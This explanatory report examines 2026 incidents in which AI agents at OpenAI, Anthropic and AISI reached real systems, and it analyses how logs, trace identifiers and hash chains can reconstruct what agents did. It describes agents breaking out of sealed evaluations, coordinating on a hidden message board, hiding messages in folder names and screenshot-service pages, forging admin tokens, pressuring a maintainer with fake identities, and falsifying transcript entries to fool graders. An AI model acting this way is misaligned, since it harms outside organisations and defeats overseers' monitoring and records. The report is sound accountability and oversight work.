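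At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter. An estimate that allows for some that OpenAI overlooked suggests that the first set held about 30% of the attack.

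OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts. The investigators, who already had some of these, repeated the check on the enlarged collection. Of 100 new messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found the likely author of another six. METR concludes that the agents in this collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board. The sample supports this, but with 99 authors found out of 100, the true share of messages these agents wrote could be as low as about 94.5%.

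The check takes little effort, and an investigator can use it wherever two records cover the same events. Here it changed the findings. The investigators had been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was when they had only the partial set. The fuller set let them follow projects that involved hundreds of agents, and they learned that some agents had altered the tool results in their own transcripts. But the check measures only activity that left a message on this board. The agents also communicated in other places, which METR believes held a small minority of the traffic.

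The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, one of the simplest fields of a minimum record. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test over-represents stretches where agents saw the time often, so the order of events near the start or end of a run is less certain.

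OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the safeguards and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The arrangement depended on the company's goodwill because METR had no right of access. All but one of the transcripts METR saw came from 7 July or later. The exception, from 26 June, shows an agent discovering a message board, but METR did not check the rest of OpenAI's account of May and June, including the team's observation and the decision of 27 June. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but does not say whether they examined these two points. Both admissions embarrass OpenAI, which is some reason to believe them, although a company could still leave out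 a worse one.

The investigators searched the period they studied for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, although between three and six had briefly considered it and many had written that the attack was outside their task. A developer cannot count on one agent to report another, even with about 1,200 of them on the board.

METR and OpenAI also disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to compute the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. The motive affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them. Both organisations had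 transcripts with full reasoning text, which suggests that such records are better evidence of what agents did than of why.

### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, in six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

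Claude was told in the evaluations that it was in a simulation without internet access. The internet was available, however, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Neither company noticed for about three months. Anthropic writes that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs during the tests, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards could have revealed the problem sooner.

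The search took about a day, after the records had gone unread for twelve to sixteen weeks. Until then, nobody had asked the simple question of whether an agent that should have had no internet access had received a response from the internet. Anthropic calls the review proactive, and nobody forced it to look, but it did so because a competitor had just published an embarrassing report. Anthropic does not estimate how many incidents the review might have missed.

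Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had detected the intrusion. In one incident, a model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The removal did not lead anyone to Claude.

The stored reasoning revealed a difference between the three models that network logs could not have shown. All three had reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then argued itself out of the idea. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not an experiment.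 The scenarios also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### Three days in London

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was much quicker than Anthropic to notice what its agents were doing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, some of them began to act against real people and organisations. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team running the exercise started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

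The alert showed only unusual outbound traffic. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, with software and by hand, and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of outsiders.

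Detecting the agent in time took some luck. General security software caught it, and AISI had no monitoring designed for the exercise itself. If the agent had sent the same proposal over an ordinary connection, it would probably not have set off this alarm. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and is auditing old ones for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

### A portal in Australia

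A fourth case occurred two weeks before OpenAI's server went down in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and messages presented to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

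OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message during their daily check almost 36 hours later and began to verify the flaw on 14 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

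According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting can prevent vague warnings that waste an agency's time and mistaken ones that do harm, but it left the government unaware for 29 days of a way into its server that OpenAI knew about and anyone else might have found.

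Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to notice the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### How long each discovery took

| Behaviour | Began | Where the record was | Who noticed, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board at OpenAI | 12 May | Files on the server, training transcripts | An internal team, around 26 May; OpenAI recognised the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 14 days; 69 days |
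| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's transcripts and message board | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 2 days; 9 days |
| Claude's access to three organisations | April (earliest) | Evaluation transcripts, network logs | Anthropic, 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks (earliest) |
| Actions against real people in AISI's exercise | 25 July | Outgoing traffic, transcripts | AISI's security team, 28 July | 3 days |
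| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI's training and evaluation runs | OpenAI, by 12 August; Services Australia, 11 September | 54 days; 84 days |

Security monitoring produced the fast discovery at AISI and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Nobody found any of these behaviours quickly by reading transcripts, because nobody routinely read them. But the security alerts worked only when an agent did something conspicuous, such as scanning a network or overloading a server. Claude's intrusions used an open connection and basic techniques, and people found them only by searching the transcripts.

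Two of the discoveries also came from following up on another. Anthropic searched its runs because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while looking back through its records after the same incident. Without that incident, both sets of records might have stayed unread for much longer.

### Four places where the chain broke

A record leads to action only if someone makes it, reads it, judges it correctly and tells the person who can respond. The incidents include failures at every step except perhaps the first.

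None of the companies' investigations failed because there was no record at all, but this is partly because an incident without any record would not be in the table. METR estimates that environment resets erased the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The Medicare portal may be a larger gap, because the Australian government may have had no usable log of the break-in. If there was one, nobody read it in time.

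Unread records account for most of the delay at Anthropic, for the first 54 days of the Medicare case and for the first 14 days of the message board. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but it had concentrated on the coding agents that staff used and not on training and evaluation runs. More logging would have changed nothing here. Reading a small sample might have, depending on how common the behaviour was:

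| Runs | Share with the behaviour | Random sample | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | 6 of 141,006 | 100 runs | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, if there were 50,000 | About 1,200 of 50,000 | 100 runs | 91% |
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 10 runs | 93% |

The figure of 50,000 is an assumption, because METR says only that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The 91% applies to the whole period. In the first few hours only about 50 agents had joined the board, so the same sample would have had roughly a 10% chance of including one. Still, routinely reading 100 runs a day would probably have turned up the board before the intrusion ended, though the same routine at Anthropic would almost certainly have found nothing.

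The message board would have been an even better place to look. When OpenAI copied that part of the server on 20 July, it held about 20 million entries, and METR's impression is that fewer than 5% of those outside the board were ordinary package traffic. Anyone who opened ten entries at random would very likely have seen that the server had a second use.

OpenAI took 69 days to understand the message board, and the last 23 were due to misjudgement. On 27 June and again on 5 July, the responders saw much of what mattered but treated it as an ordinary security issue. Their error looks worse in hindsight than it was, because they did not know that an intrusion at another company would follow. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. It is now listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination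 between agents, and it intends to settle in advance who may stop a run. Such a list would have covered the message board, but it will not cover behaviour that nobody has anticipated unless it also requires staff to escalate anything they cannot explain.

The 32 days between the team's observation on 26 May and the alert on 27 June are harder to classify. The team may have understood what it had seen and told nobody, which would be a failure of communication, or it may have misjudged the evidence and thought the board was just a curiosity.

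There is no such doubt in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the incident, but the agency heard nothing for 29 days. Yet OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory a day after finding the damage, and told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had entered. Software companies have long reported flaws to one another, and they know whom to contact and are expected to act quickly. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling a foreign government that an agent had broken into one of its servers, and its warning went to an inbox for tips from the public.

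## Where does the trail break when a system acts through many interfaces?

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, both companies held records of the same intrusion, but neither knew the records were related. The agents had acted through machines run by several organisations, and no common identifier linked their actions across those machines. An agent doing ordinary work can pass through just as many companies' systems.

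### One seat, six records

Suppose Ana asks her AI travel agent to add an aisle seat to her Oslo booking. The model writes a tool call, and the harness sends it to a tool server, a program, possibly run by another company, that offers tools to agents. The tool server passes the request to a booking site. At the airline, a second AI agent that handles seat requests picks 14C. The airline's reservation system then changes the ticket and charges Ana's card €18.

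| Step | Who holds the record | Identifier in the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the tool call | Model provider | Request number, the vendor's API key | Who Ana is; whether anyone carried out the call |
| Harness runs it | Ana's vendor | Run ID, step ID | Text that the harness has cut from the conversation |
| Tool server translates it | The tool's operator | Its own request number | What Ana originally wrote |
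| Booking site forwards it | Booking site | The vendor's account number | Which run, and which of the vendor's customers |
| Airline's agent picks a seat | Airline | Conversation number | Everything before the message that arrived |
| Ticket changes, card is debited | Airline, Ana's bank | Booking reference, card transaction number | Why it happened |

If Ana gets a window seat instead, the mistake could be in her agent's message, the tool server's translation or the airline agent's choice. To find out, an investigator has to match the six records, which is possible only if each neighbouring pair has something in common.

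### How a trace identifier travels

Within one company, engineers solve this with a trace identifier. The harness generates a long random number for the run and attaches it to every outgoing request, along with the number of the step that sent it. Trace Context, the usual web format, puts both numbers in a header, a line of data sent with the request but separate from its content. The receiving program logs both numbers, gives its own step a new number, and passes that on with the trace identifier.

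| Program | Trace | Own step | Caused by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 4bf9… | 07 | 06 |
| Tool server | 4bf9… | 21 | 07 |
| Booking site | 4bf9… | 88 | 21 |

A search for 4bf9 finds all three entries, and the last column puts them in order even if the three clocks disagree.

This works only if every program logs and forwards the numbers. The booking site may have good reasons to discard them. An outsider can write anything into a header, including a number copied from somebody else's run, and forwarding it would let the site's partners see which requests belong together. If the site discards the numbers, it starts its own trace without 4bf9. The tool server can still link the two traces if the site's reply includes the site's own request number and the tool server logs it. But an investigator would then need the site to agree to look that number up.

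The trail is harder to preserve if the airline has no interface for programs and Ana's agent uses its website through a browser, clicking as a person would. The airline then records the visit as Ana's. The harness may record only a click at a certain point on the screen, which means little without a picture of the page. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by the Google engineers Shah and Kathrotia (2026), recommends logging the element the agent clicked and a hash of the screenshot. It also recommends archiving the original images, because nobody can retrieve the earlier state of a page once it changes.

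A shared account causes a different kind of break. Suppose the vendor makes all its bookings through one corporate account. The booking site may log 300 requests in an hour, all from the same customer. If two of them concern the same flight, only their timestamps may distinguish them. The log is accurate, but it identifies only the vendor and doesn't show which request traces back to Ana.

### What 95% at each step amounts to

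Suppose each of the six steps leaves a usable record with probability 0.95, and a loss at one step has no effect on the others. The chance that an investigator can reconstruct the whole chain is:

0.95^6 ≈ 0.735

If each step independently has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, the chance of reconstructing a complete six-step chain is about 74% (0.95^6 ≈ 0.735). For a ten-step chain, it falls to about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). To reconstruct 95% of chains, the organisations involved would need usable records for about 99.1% of steps if the chains have six steps, and about 99.5% if they have ten.

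In practice, the losses are not independent. METR found that resets of an agent's environment wiped recent parts of its transcript, so the tool calls and results from that stretch disappeared together. If all six records were always kept or lost together, the chain would be complete 95% of the time, compared with 74% if the losses were independent, but in the remaining 5% the investigator would have nothing. Other gaps are permanent. For example, every chain that passes through a booking site that keeps no logs will be incomplete.

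Gaps may also be more common in the runs that matter most. Suppose one run in 100 leaves the usual path, for instance by working through a stranger's server, and each step in that run leaves a usable record only 60% of the time. If steps in the other 99 runs leave one 95.35% of the time, the average is still 95%. An investigator could reconstruct about 75% of the ordinary six-step chains but fewer than 5% of the unusual ones (0.6^6 ≈ 0.047). A vendor that measured only average coverage would not notice the difference.

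### How Hugging Face rebuilt the intrusion

Hugging Face had to reconstruct July's intrusion without a common identifier. According to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

Much of the detail came from a sandbox (an isolated computer for running code) that belonged to neither company. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had left it open to the public, and the agents had taken it over to use as a base. Hugging Face managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Those logs contained the commands the agents had typed, and Hugging Face's own logs, from its API and from the machines that process datasets, recorded the effects.

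The sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal cluster, so a list of connections would not have linked the agents' commands to their effects. The agents got in by uploading datasets that made the processing machines return secrets or run code, and they collected much of the output from other datasets. A dataset's name could therefore serve as an improvised trace identifier, because it would appear in the upload command on the sandbox, in the API's log of the upload, and on the machine that opened the file.

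Matching the records was still difficult. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path, and that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical. Hugging Face used AI models to rebuild the timeline. It tried commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which deciphered most, but not all, of the material the agents had encrypted and split into pieces.

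The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later clarified that the agents were active inside its systems for only about two and a half of those four and a half days. Hugging Face's internal logs could not show what the agents had done elsewhere during the first two days. If the sandbox had kept no logs, or if Hugging Face had failed to retrieve them, its timeline for those days would be almost empty. The count of 17,600 is a minimum, since it includes only actions that left something to recover.

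Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company still did not know which model was behind them, or whether it was a hosted model or one that anybody could download. The later timeline, written after OpenAI had come forward, calls the intruder "the agent", in the singular, while METR, working from OpenAI's transcripts, counted about 700 agents in the attack. Hugging Face could see the commands typed on the sandbox, but apparently not how many separate runs they came from.

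The two companies also date the start of the attack differently. Dubach reports that Hugging Face puts the first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed access of this kind inside the Modal customer's sandbox at 11:34, seven and a half hours later. The companies may be describing different machines or applying different standards of proof, or Hugging Face may have recovered an action that OpenAI's search missed. Someone would have to compare the two sets of logs to find out.

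### What joined the two investigations

On 20 July, OpenAI connected its investigation with Hugging Face's through three details that appeared in both. One was the pair of stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server, Artifactory, and the outside account where the agents had stored files. The account belonged to a user of a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

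These details vary in strength as evidence. Some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used were already in a public dataset, so a credential match might mean only that two intruders had read the same leak. OpenAI itself says the match makes a common incident possible. The storage account is better evidence because the agents had stored material there from 9 to 13 July, but its password had also leaked publicly. The hostname is probably the strongest evidence, since an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to send traffic through OpenAI's package server or to mention it. Together, the three details make coincidence very unlikely.

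None of the three was meant as an identifier, and investigators could compare them only because people at the two companies were talking. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days earlier. OpenAI's staff would presumably have found the attack at once if they had searched their transcripts for "Hugging Face" that day, but they had no particular reason to suspect their own agents.

### Whose action was it?

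Investigators who have found the right company still need to find the right run. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential so that their agents could fetch software packages. The server could therefore record which credential was used to leave a message, but not which workload had used it, so METR had to trace messages to their authors through the transcripts.

A system that uses stolen credentials leaves a trail that leads to an innocent person. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in the public dataset and posted them for other agents to use. Hugging Face's logs would show any action taken with one of them as the work of the customer whose credential had leaked, so an investigator who trusted the account name would start by questioning that customer.

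The names agents gave themselves were not much more reliable. The founder of the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task chose a variant of that name to distinguish itself. METR reports that its investigators took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was a name.

According to *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a commentary on METR's findings, the agents also had no way to check who had written a message on the board, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to attach digital signatures, which others could check against a published key. By the end of 13 July, 429 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board were signed, or about 0.7%. A signature proves only that the same key signed two messages, so an investigator still needs the transcript to learn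 which run held the key.

Exact times would help trace actions when names don't. METR had to estimate when each action took place. OpenAI retrieved exact times for only 20 tool calls, which METR used to check its method.

Estimated times may be too rough for matching one company's records with another's. Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions over about 108 hours average one every 22 seconds. If an investigator can date an agent's command to within 10 seconds either way, that window will contain about one recovered action by chance alone. At five minutes either way, it would contain about 27, and many more in the busiest hours. The investigator would then have to compare the content of the actions, which is a poor guide when hundreds of agents are copying one another's methods. A shared request number would remove the need to match records by time or content.

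### Gaps inside the harness

The trail can also break before an action leaves the vendor's machines. A harness constantly moves text between the model's current input, the stored history, long-term memory and the outside world. Shah and Kathrotia argue that most logs record the model's inputs and tool calls but not these transfers.

One such transfer is compaction, the summarising of older conversation, which could make the agent lose Ana's €300 limit. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the conditions users had set, so the harness needs to record what each summary left out.

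Memory carried between runs can lose the origin of a claim. Suppose the travel agent reads a forum post in which a stranger claims that an airline never checks student status, and later condenses its notes to "This airline does not check student status." The note now states the claim as fact and omits where it came from. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The record therefore needs a link from the note to its source, as well as a log entry each time the agent writes or reads the note.

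Resets leave the opposite kind of gap, where an effect survives but the record of its cause is lost. Resetting an agent's environment during the July incident erased recent transcript history and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but any messages it had left on the board remained. Both the agent and a later investigator could therefore find a message from a period of work for which they had no other record.

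A reset may also be incomplete. To save computation, the server that runs a model can store intermediate results for text the model has already read. If the harness undoes a step but the server keeps those results, the deleted text may still influence the model even though it no longer appears in the input. Shah and Kathrotia report that this changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases in a study of open-weight models. They expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps its state between turns. A log of the complete input, normally the best evidence of why an agent did something, would then be misleading.

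An agent can also reuse an approval by mistake. Suppose Ana approves one payment of €18. The agent pays, the harness crashes and resumes, and the agent pays again under the same approval. Each payment looks authorised when an investigator reads its record on its own. The harness has to count the uses of each approval and store that count where a restart won't erase it.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a log format that covers these transfers on 240 runs, half of which contained planted faults. Their method traced 98.3% of the faults to the exact step that caused them when it used their format, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone and 10.8% for records modelled on OpenTelemetry's conventions. The comparison favours their format because they planted the kinds of faults it was designed to record. Their test of removing fields one group at a time is more useful. Removing the links that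 show where each piece of text came from lowered their format's figure to 48.3%, the largest drop for any group.

### Messages through services that were not built for them

Tool-call logs describe an agent's use of a service in terms of the service's official purpose. When agents at OpenAI put messages in the names of folders they created on the package server, the log recorded the creation of folders. METR describes agents that also requested discussion pages with made-up names from a software hosting site, because the package server stored the requested names where other agents could read them. A reviewer counting failed page requests would not have known that these were messages.

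In one case, the agents built a chain of services in which each company saw only routine activity. According to OpenAI, the agents used a public web-testing service to construct a very long web address that contained a small web page with a program inside, and gave that address to a website that takes screenshots of pages. The screenshot service's browser ran the program, which requested data from outside services and wrote the answers onto the page. The agents received the page as an image and read the data from it. In at least one instance, the data came from one of Hugging Face's production machines.

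| Record holder | What its log could show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | A request to a public web-testing service |
| Screenshot service | A customer who wants a picture of a page |
| Hugging Face | A data request with a valid credential, from the screenshot service's browser |
| OpenAI's harness | An image, followed by a program that reads text from images |

Without help from the screenshot service's operator, Hugging Face could trace the request only as far as that service. Of these records, only the transcript could show the request's purpose, because it also contains the agent's reasoning and the code it wrote.

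Agents also issued commands without contacting the machines that carried them out. On compromised Hugging Face machines, they installed a script that checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. A separate run later read four of the result files, so it too obtained data from the machines without contacting them. To connect the agent that wrote an instruction, the machine that ran it and the run that used the result, an investigator needs a record of every change to the dataset and of everyone who read it.

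### Effects after the run has ended

A trace normally ends with the run, but some of what an agent starts continues afterwards. METR found that agents had set up programs that activated when an agent submitted its answer and sent information about the scoring system back to the message board after that agent had stopped running. On 9 July OpenAI's package server issued access tokens that were valid for a year. A person or agent who finds an unrevoked token next spring can use it, and the trace of the later run will contain no reference to the earlier one.

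On 13 July, agents obtained the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different internal model found key material and token-forging code that earlier runs had left in the server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. A trace of the later run would begin with the discovery of these files and would not show that they came from another model's runs six days earlier. OpenAI could connect the two through the files themselves, which suggests that a record should include the hash of each file an agent leaves on a shared system or picks up from one.

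Delays can be much longer outside a laboratory. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff, where bias might become apparent only when results from many companies are combined. By then there may be no single action to trace. An investigator would need to know which companies had used the agent, which version they had used and for which decisions, perhaps years after the content of the runs had been deleted.

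### What each remedy can mend

An agent identifier would tell the receiving company whom to contact with questions. Chan and colleagues compare it to a watermark, a hidden mark showing that text or images came from an AI model, but the identifier would cover everything an agent does, including requests to outside services. Without a signature, any program could copy the identifier, and it works only if a site chooses to read it. It would also have helped little on 11 July, because agents that act through stolen credentials and a stranger's sandbox are unlikely to identify themselves. Identifiers are most useful for accidents and disputes in permitted work.

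Separate credentials for each run would have had a better chance, because the package server could have attributed each folder to a run. OpenAI could then have noticed within hours that supposedly isolated runs were writing to the same place. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends short-lived credentials with the fewest possible rights. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt server again by 8 July. Removing a shared credential improves attribution only if each run gets its own and the server refuses anonymous requests.

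Even when each run has its own credential, the credential identifies the run that received it, which may not be the run that used it. The agents in July routinely posted credentials for others to use, and those with administrator rights created new accounts, 22 of which OpenAI had to remove. An operator can look for shared credentials by checking whether one issued to one run appears in requests from another run's machine. Per-run credentials are harder to arrange with outside companies, since a booking site may be unwilling to open a new account for each of a vendor's 10,000 daily runs.

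A gateway, a single point through which all calls must pass, can log every request in one format with one clock, and agents cannot bypass it unless they find another way out. OpenAI's package server was a limited gateway, installed so that agents would not contact public software libraries directly, but the agents used it as their exit to the internet and their meeting place. When a gateway fetches something for an agent, the receiving company sees the gateway's address instead of the agent's. OpenAI now restricts outgoing traffic at two independent levels, so a flaw in one service no longer opens a path to the internet by itself. But a gateway cannot record what happens beyond it. Once the agents controlled the sandbox at Modal, programs they started there could act without sending anything back through OpenAI.

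Records at the receiving end can fill some of these gaps. If the sender and the receiver each keep a usable record of every step with probability 0.95, independently, the chance that at least one of them has it is 0.9975. The chance of reconstructing a six-step chain then rises from 74% to 98.5% (0.9975^6 ≈ 0.985). Hugging Face's case shows how valuable the second record is, but Hugging Face also had staff who could analyse thousands of events over a few days. Many of the websites an agent visits have no such staff and few logs. The calculation also assumes that investigators can match the two records, which requires a common identifier or precise times.

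A shared format would make records easier to match. Hugging Face had to combine command histories with several kinds of platform log, and METR had to reconstruct messages from folder names. But companies can agree on field names and still leave the fields empty. OpenTelemetry's conventions are currently the closest thing to a common format, and Shah and Kathrotia point out that the conventions have no fields for the source and trustworthiness of a piece of text, what a summary left out, or how often an agent has used an approval.

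Vendors could begin with a smaller step that needs no one else's agreement. When an outside service returns a request number, booking reference or transaction code, the harness can store it with its own run and step IDs. If Ana's bank asks about the €18, her vendor can then find the run with one search for the transaction code. This doesn't help when a service returns no identifier, and it works only if the vendor's record still exists, unchanged, when the bank asks.

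## Can the records themselves be trusted?

When Ana's bank asks about the €18 charge, the vendor may have a record of it, but the bank has to decide how far to believe it. A log has integrity if nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, is complete if nothing is missing, and is true if its entries describe what happened. It can have one of these properties without the others. If the software logged an approval that Ana never gave, and nobody has changed the entry since, the log has integrity but is false. If the log omits a second payment, the bank will reach the wrong answer even if every entry is true.

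### How a hash chain exposes a change

The simplest way to protect the records' integrity is append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. It works only against people and agents who can't change the storage settings. Somebody with administrator rights may be able to switch the protection off, edit an entry and switch it on again.

A hash chain doesn't prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry together with the previous hash:

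h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, || joins the two, and H is the hash function. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody can in practice find two texts with the same hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so their chain starts from a fixed word.

A toy version with three-digit hashes is easy to check by hand. Suppose H multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the record and keeps the last three digits of the result. The starting hash is 001. Ana sets a limit of €300, the agent buys a ticket for €341 anyway, and somebody at the vendor later changes the limit in the log to €350.

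| Record | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Hash that would now fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools available: 3 | 040 | 3 | 040 |
| 2 | Spending limit: €300 | 780 | €350 | 830 |
| 3 | Lowest fare found: €341 | 201 | €341 | 051 |
| 4 | Payment: €341 | 778 | €341 | 228 |

For record 2, for example, 37 × 40 + 300 = 1,780, which gives 780. If the person changes only the limit, an auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 830 where the log has 780. If the person also replaces that hash, the hash in record 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, they have to replace every hash from record 2 onwards.

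### Why an outsider needs the newest hash

A computer can easily replace the hashes. The hash function is public, so anyone who can write to the log can compute a new set, and the new chain, ending in 228, passes every check. The vendor could also delete record 4, which would leave a valid chain ending in 201.

An auditor can detect both tricks if somebody outside the vendor's control received the newest hash, 778, beforehand. That could be a customer, an auditing firm or a timestamping service. One hash covers the whole log because it depends on every earlier entry, and a full-length hash reveals almost nothing about the entries' contents.

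The protection begins only when the hash reaches the outsider. If the vendor sends one every hour, somebody can still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries. A hash received at 16:00 shows only that the entries existed by 16:00, so the times written in them could still be wrong.

A dishonest vendor could keep two chains and show one to Ana and the other to her bank. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose publishing the hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, so that everyone can check their copy against the same hashes. They intend this for disputes in which no party's computers count as neutral.

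Their system collects entries in batches and repeatedly combines their hashes in pairs until one hash remains for the whole batch, a structure called a Merkle tree. To check that one entry belongs to a batch of 100, the airline needs that entry and about seven hashes, so the vendor doesn't have to show it the other 99 entries. Publishing one hash per 100 entries cost $2.30 for 100,000 entries.

### False entries in a valid chain

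If the vendor's software had written €350 in the first place, the chain would be valid and the outsider would hold a matching hash. If the software had never logged the payment, the chain would continue with the next entry. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails verify that events occurred in a certain sequence, but a hash chain supports only the weaker claim that someone recorded those entries in that order.

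The July 2026 intrusion shows that records can be falsified in practice. METR and Redwood found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases they saw were small tests, such as a harmless command followed by a result it could not have produced. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50% under a looser definition. The agents that explained why wanted to fool an automatic grader, not people.

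The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one falsified entry. The transcripts are very long, so the share of entries that are false is far smaller. The figure also covers only agents involved with the message board, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is elsewhere.

METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its AI reviewers missed several cases. It cannot rule out subtler falsification, but argues that the gap between crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace is wide, and that it would have expected to find some cases in between. This argument is reasonable, though it relies on reviewers that overlooked some of the crude tests.

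A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because the results were already false when the software recorded them. Agents also tried to change older entries, which a chain is designed to reveal, but METR found no case of them succeeding. Some edited or deleted log files they could access, but METR read transcripts produced by a separate mechanism. As far as METR could tell, nobody had altered these transcripts afterwards, but some contained false results and most were missing a little of the agent's activity.

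OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict METR, but OpenAI's graders and monitors may read logs from another part of the system. OpenAI may also mean that no agent changed a log after the software wrote it, in which case a log could still accurately store a false result. Or OpenAI's review may not have included the cases METR found.

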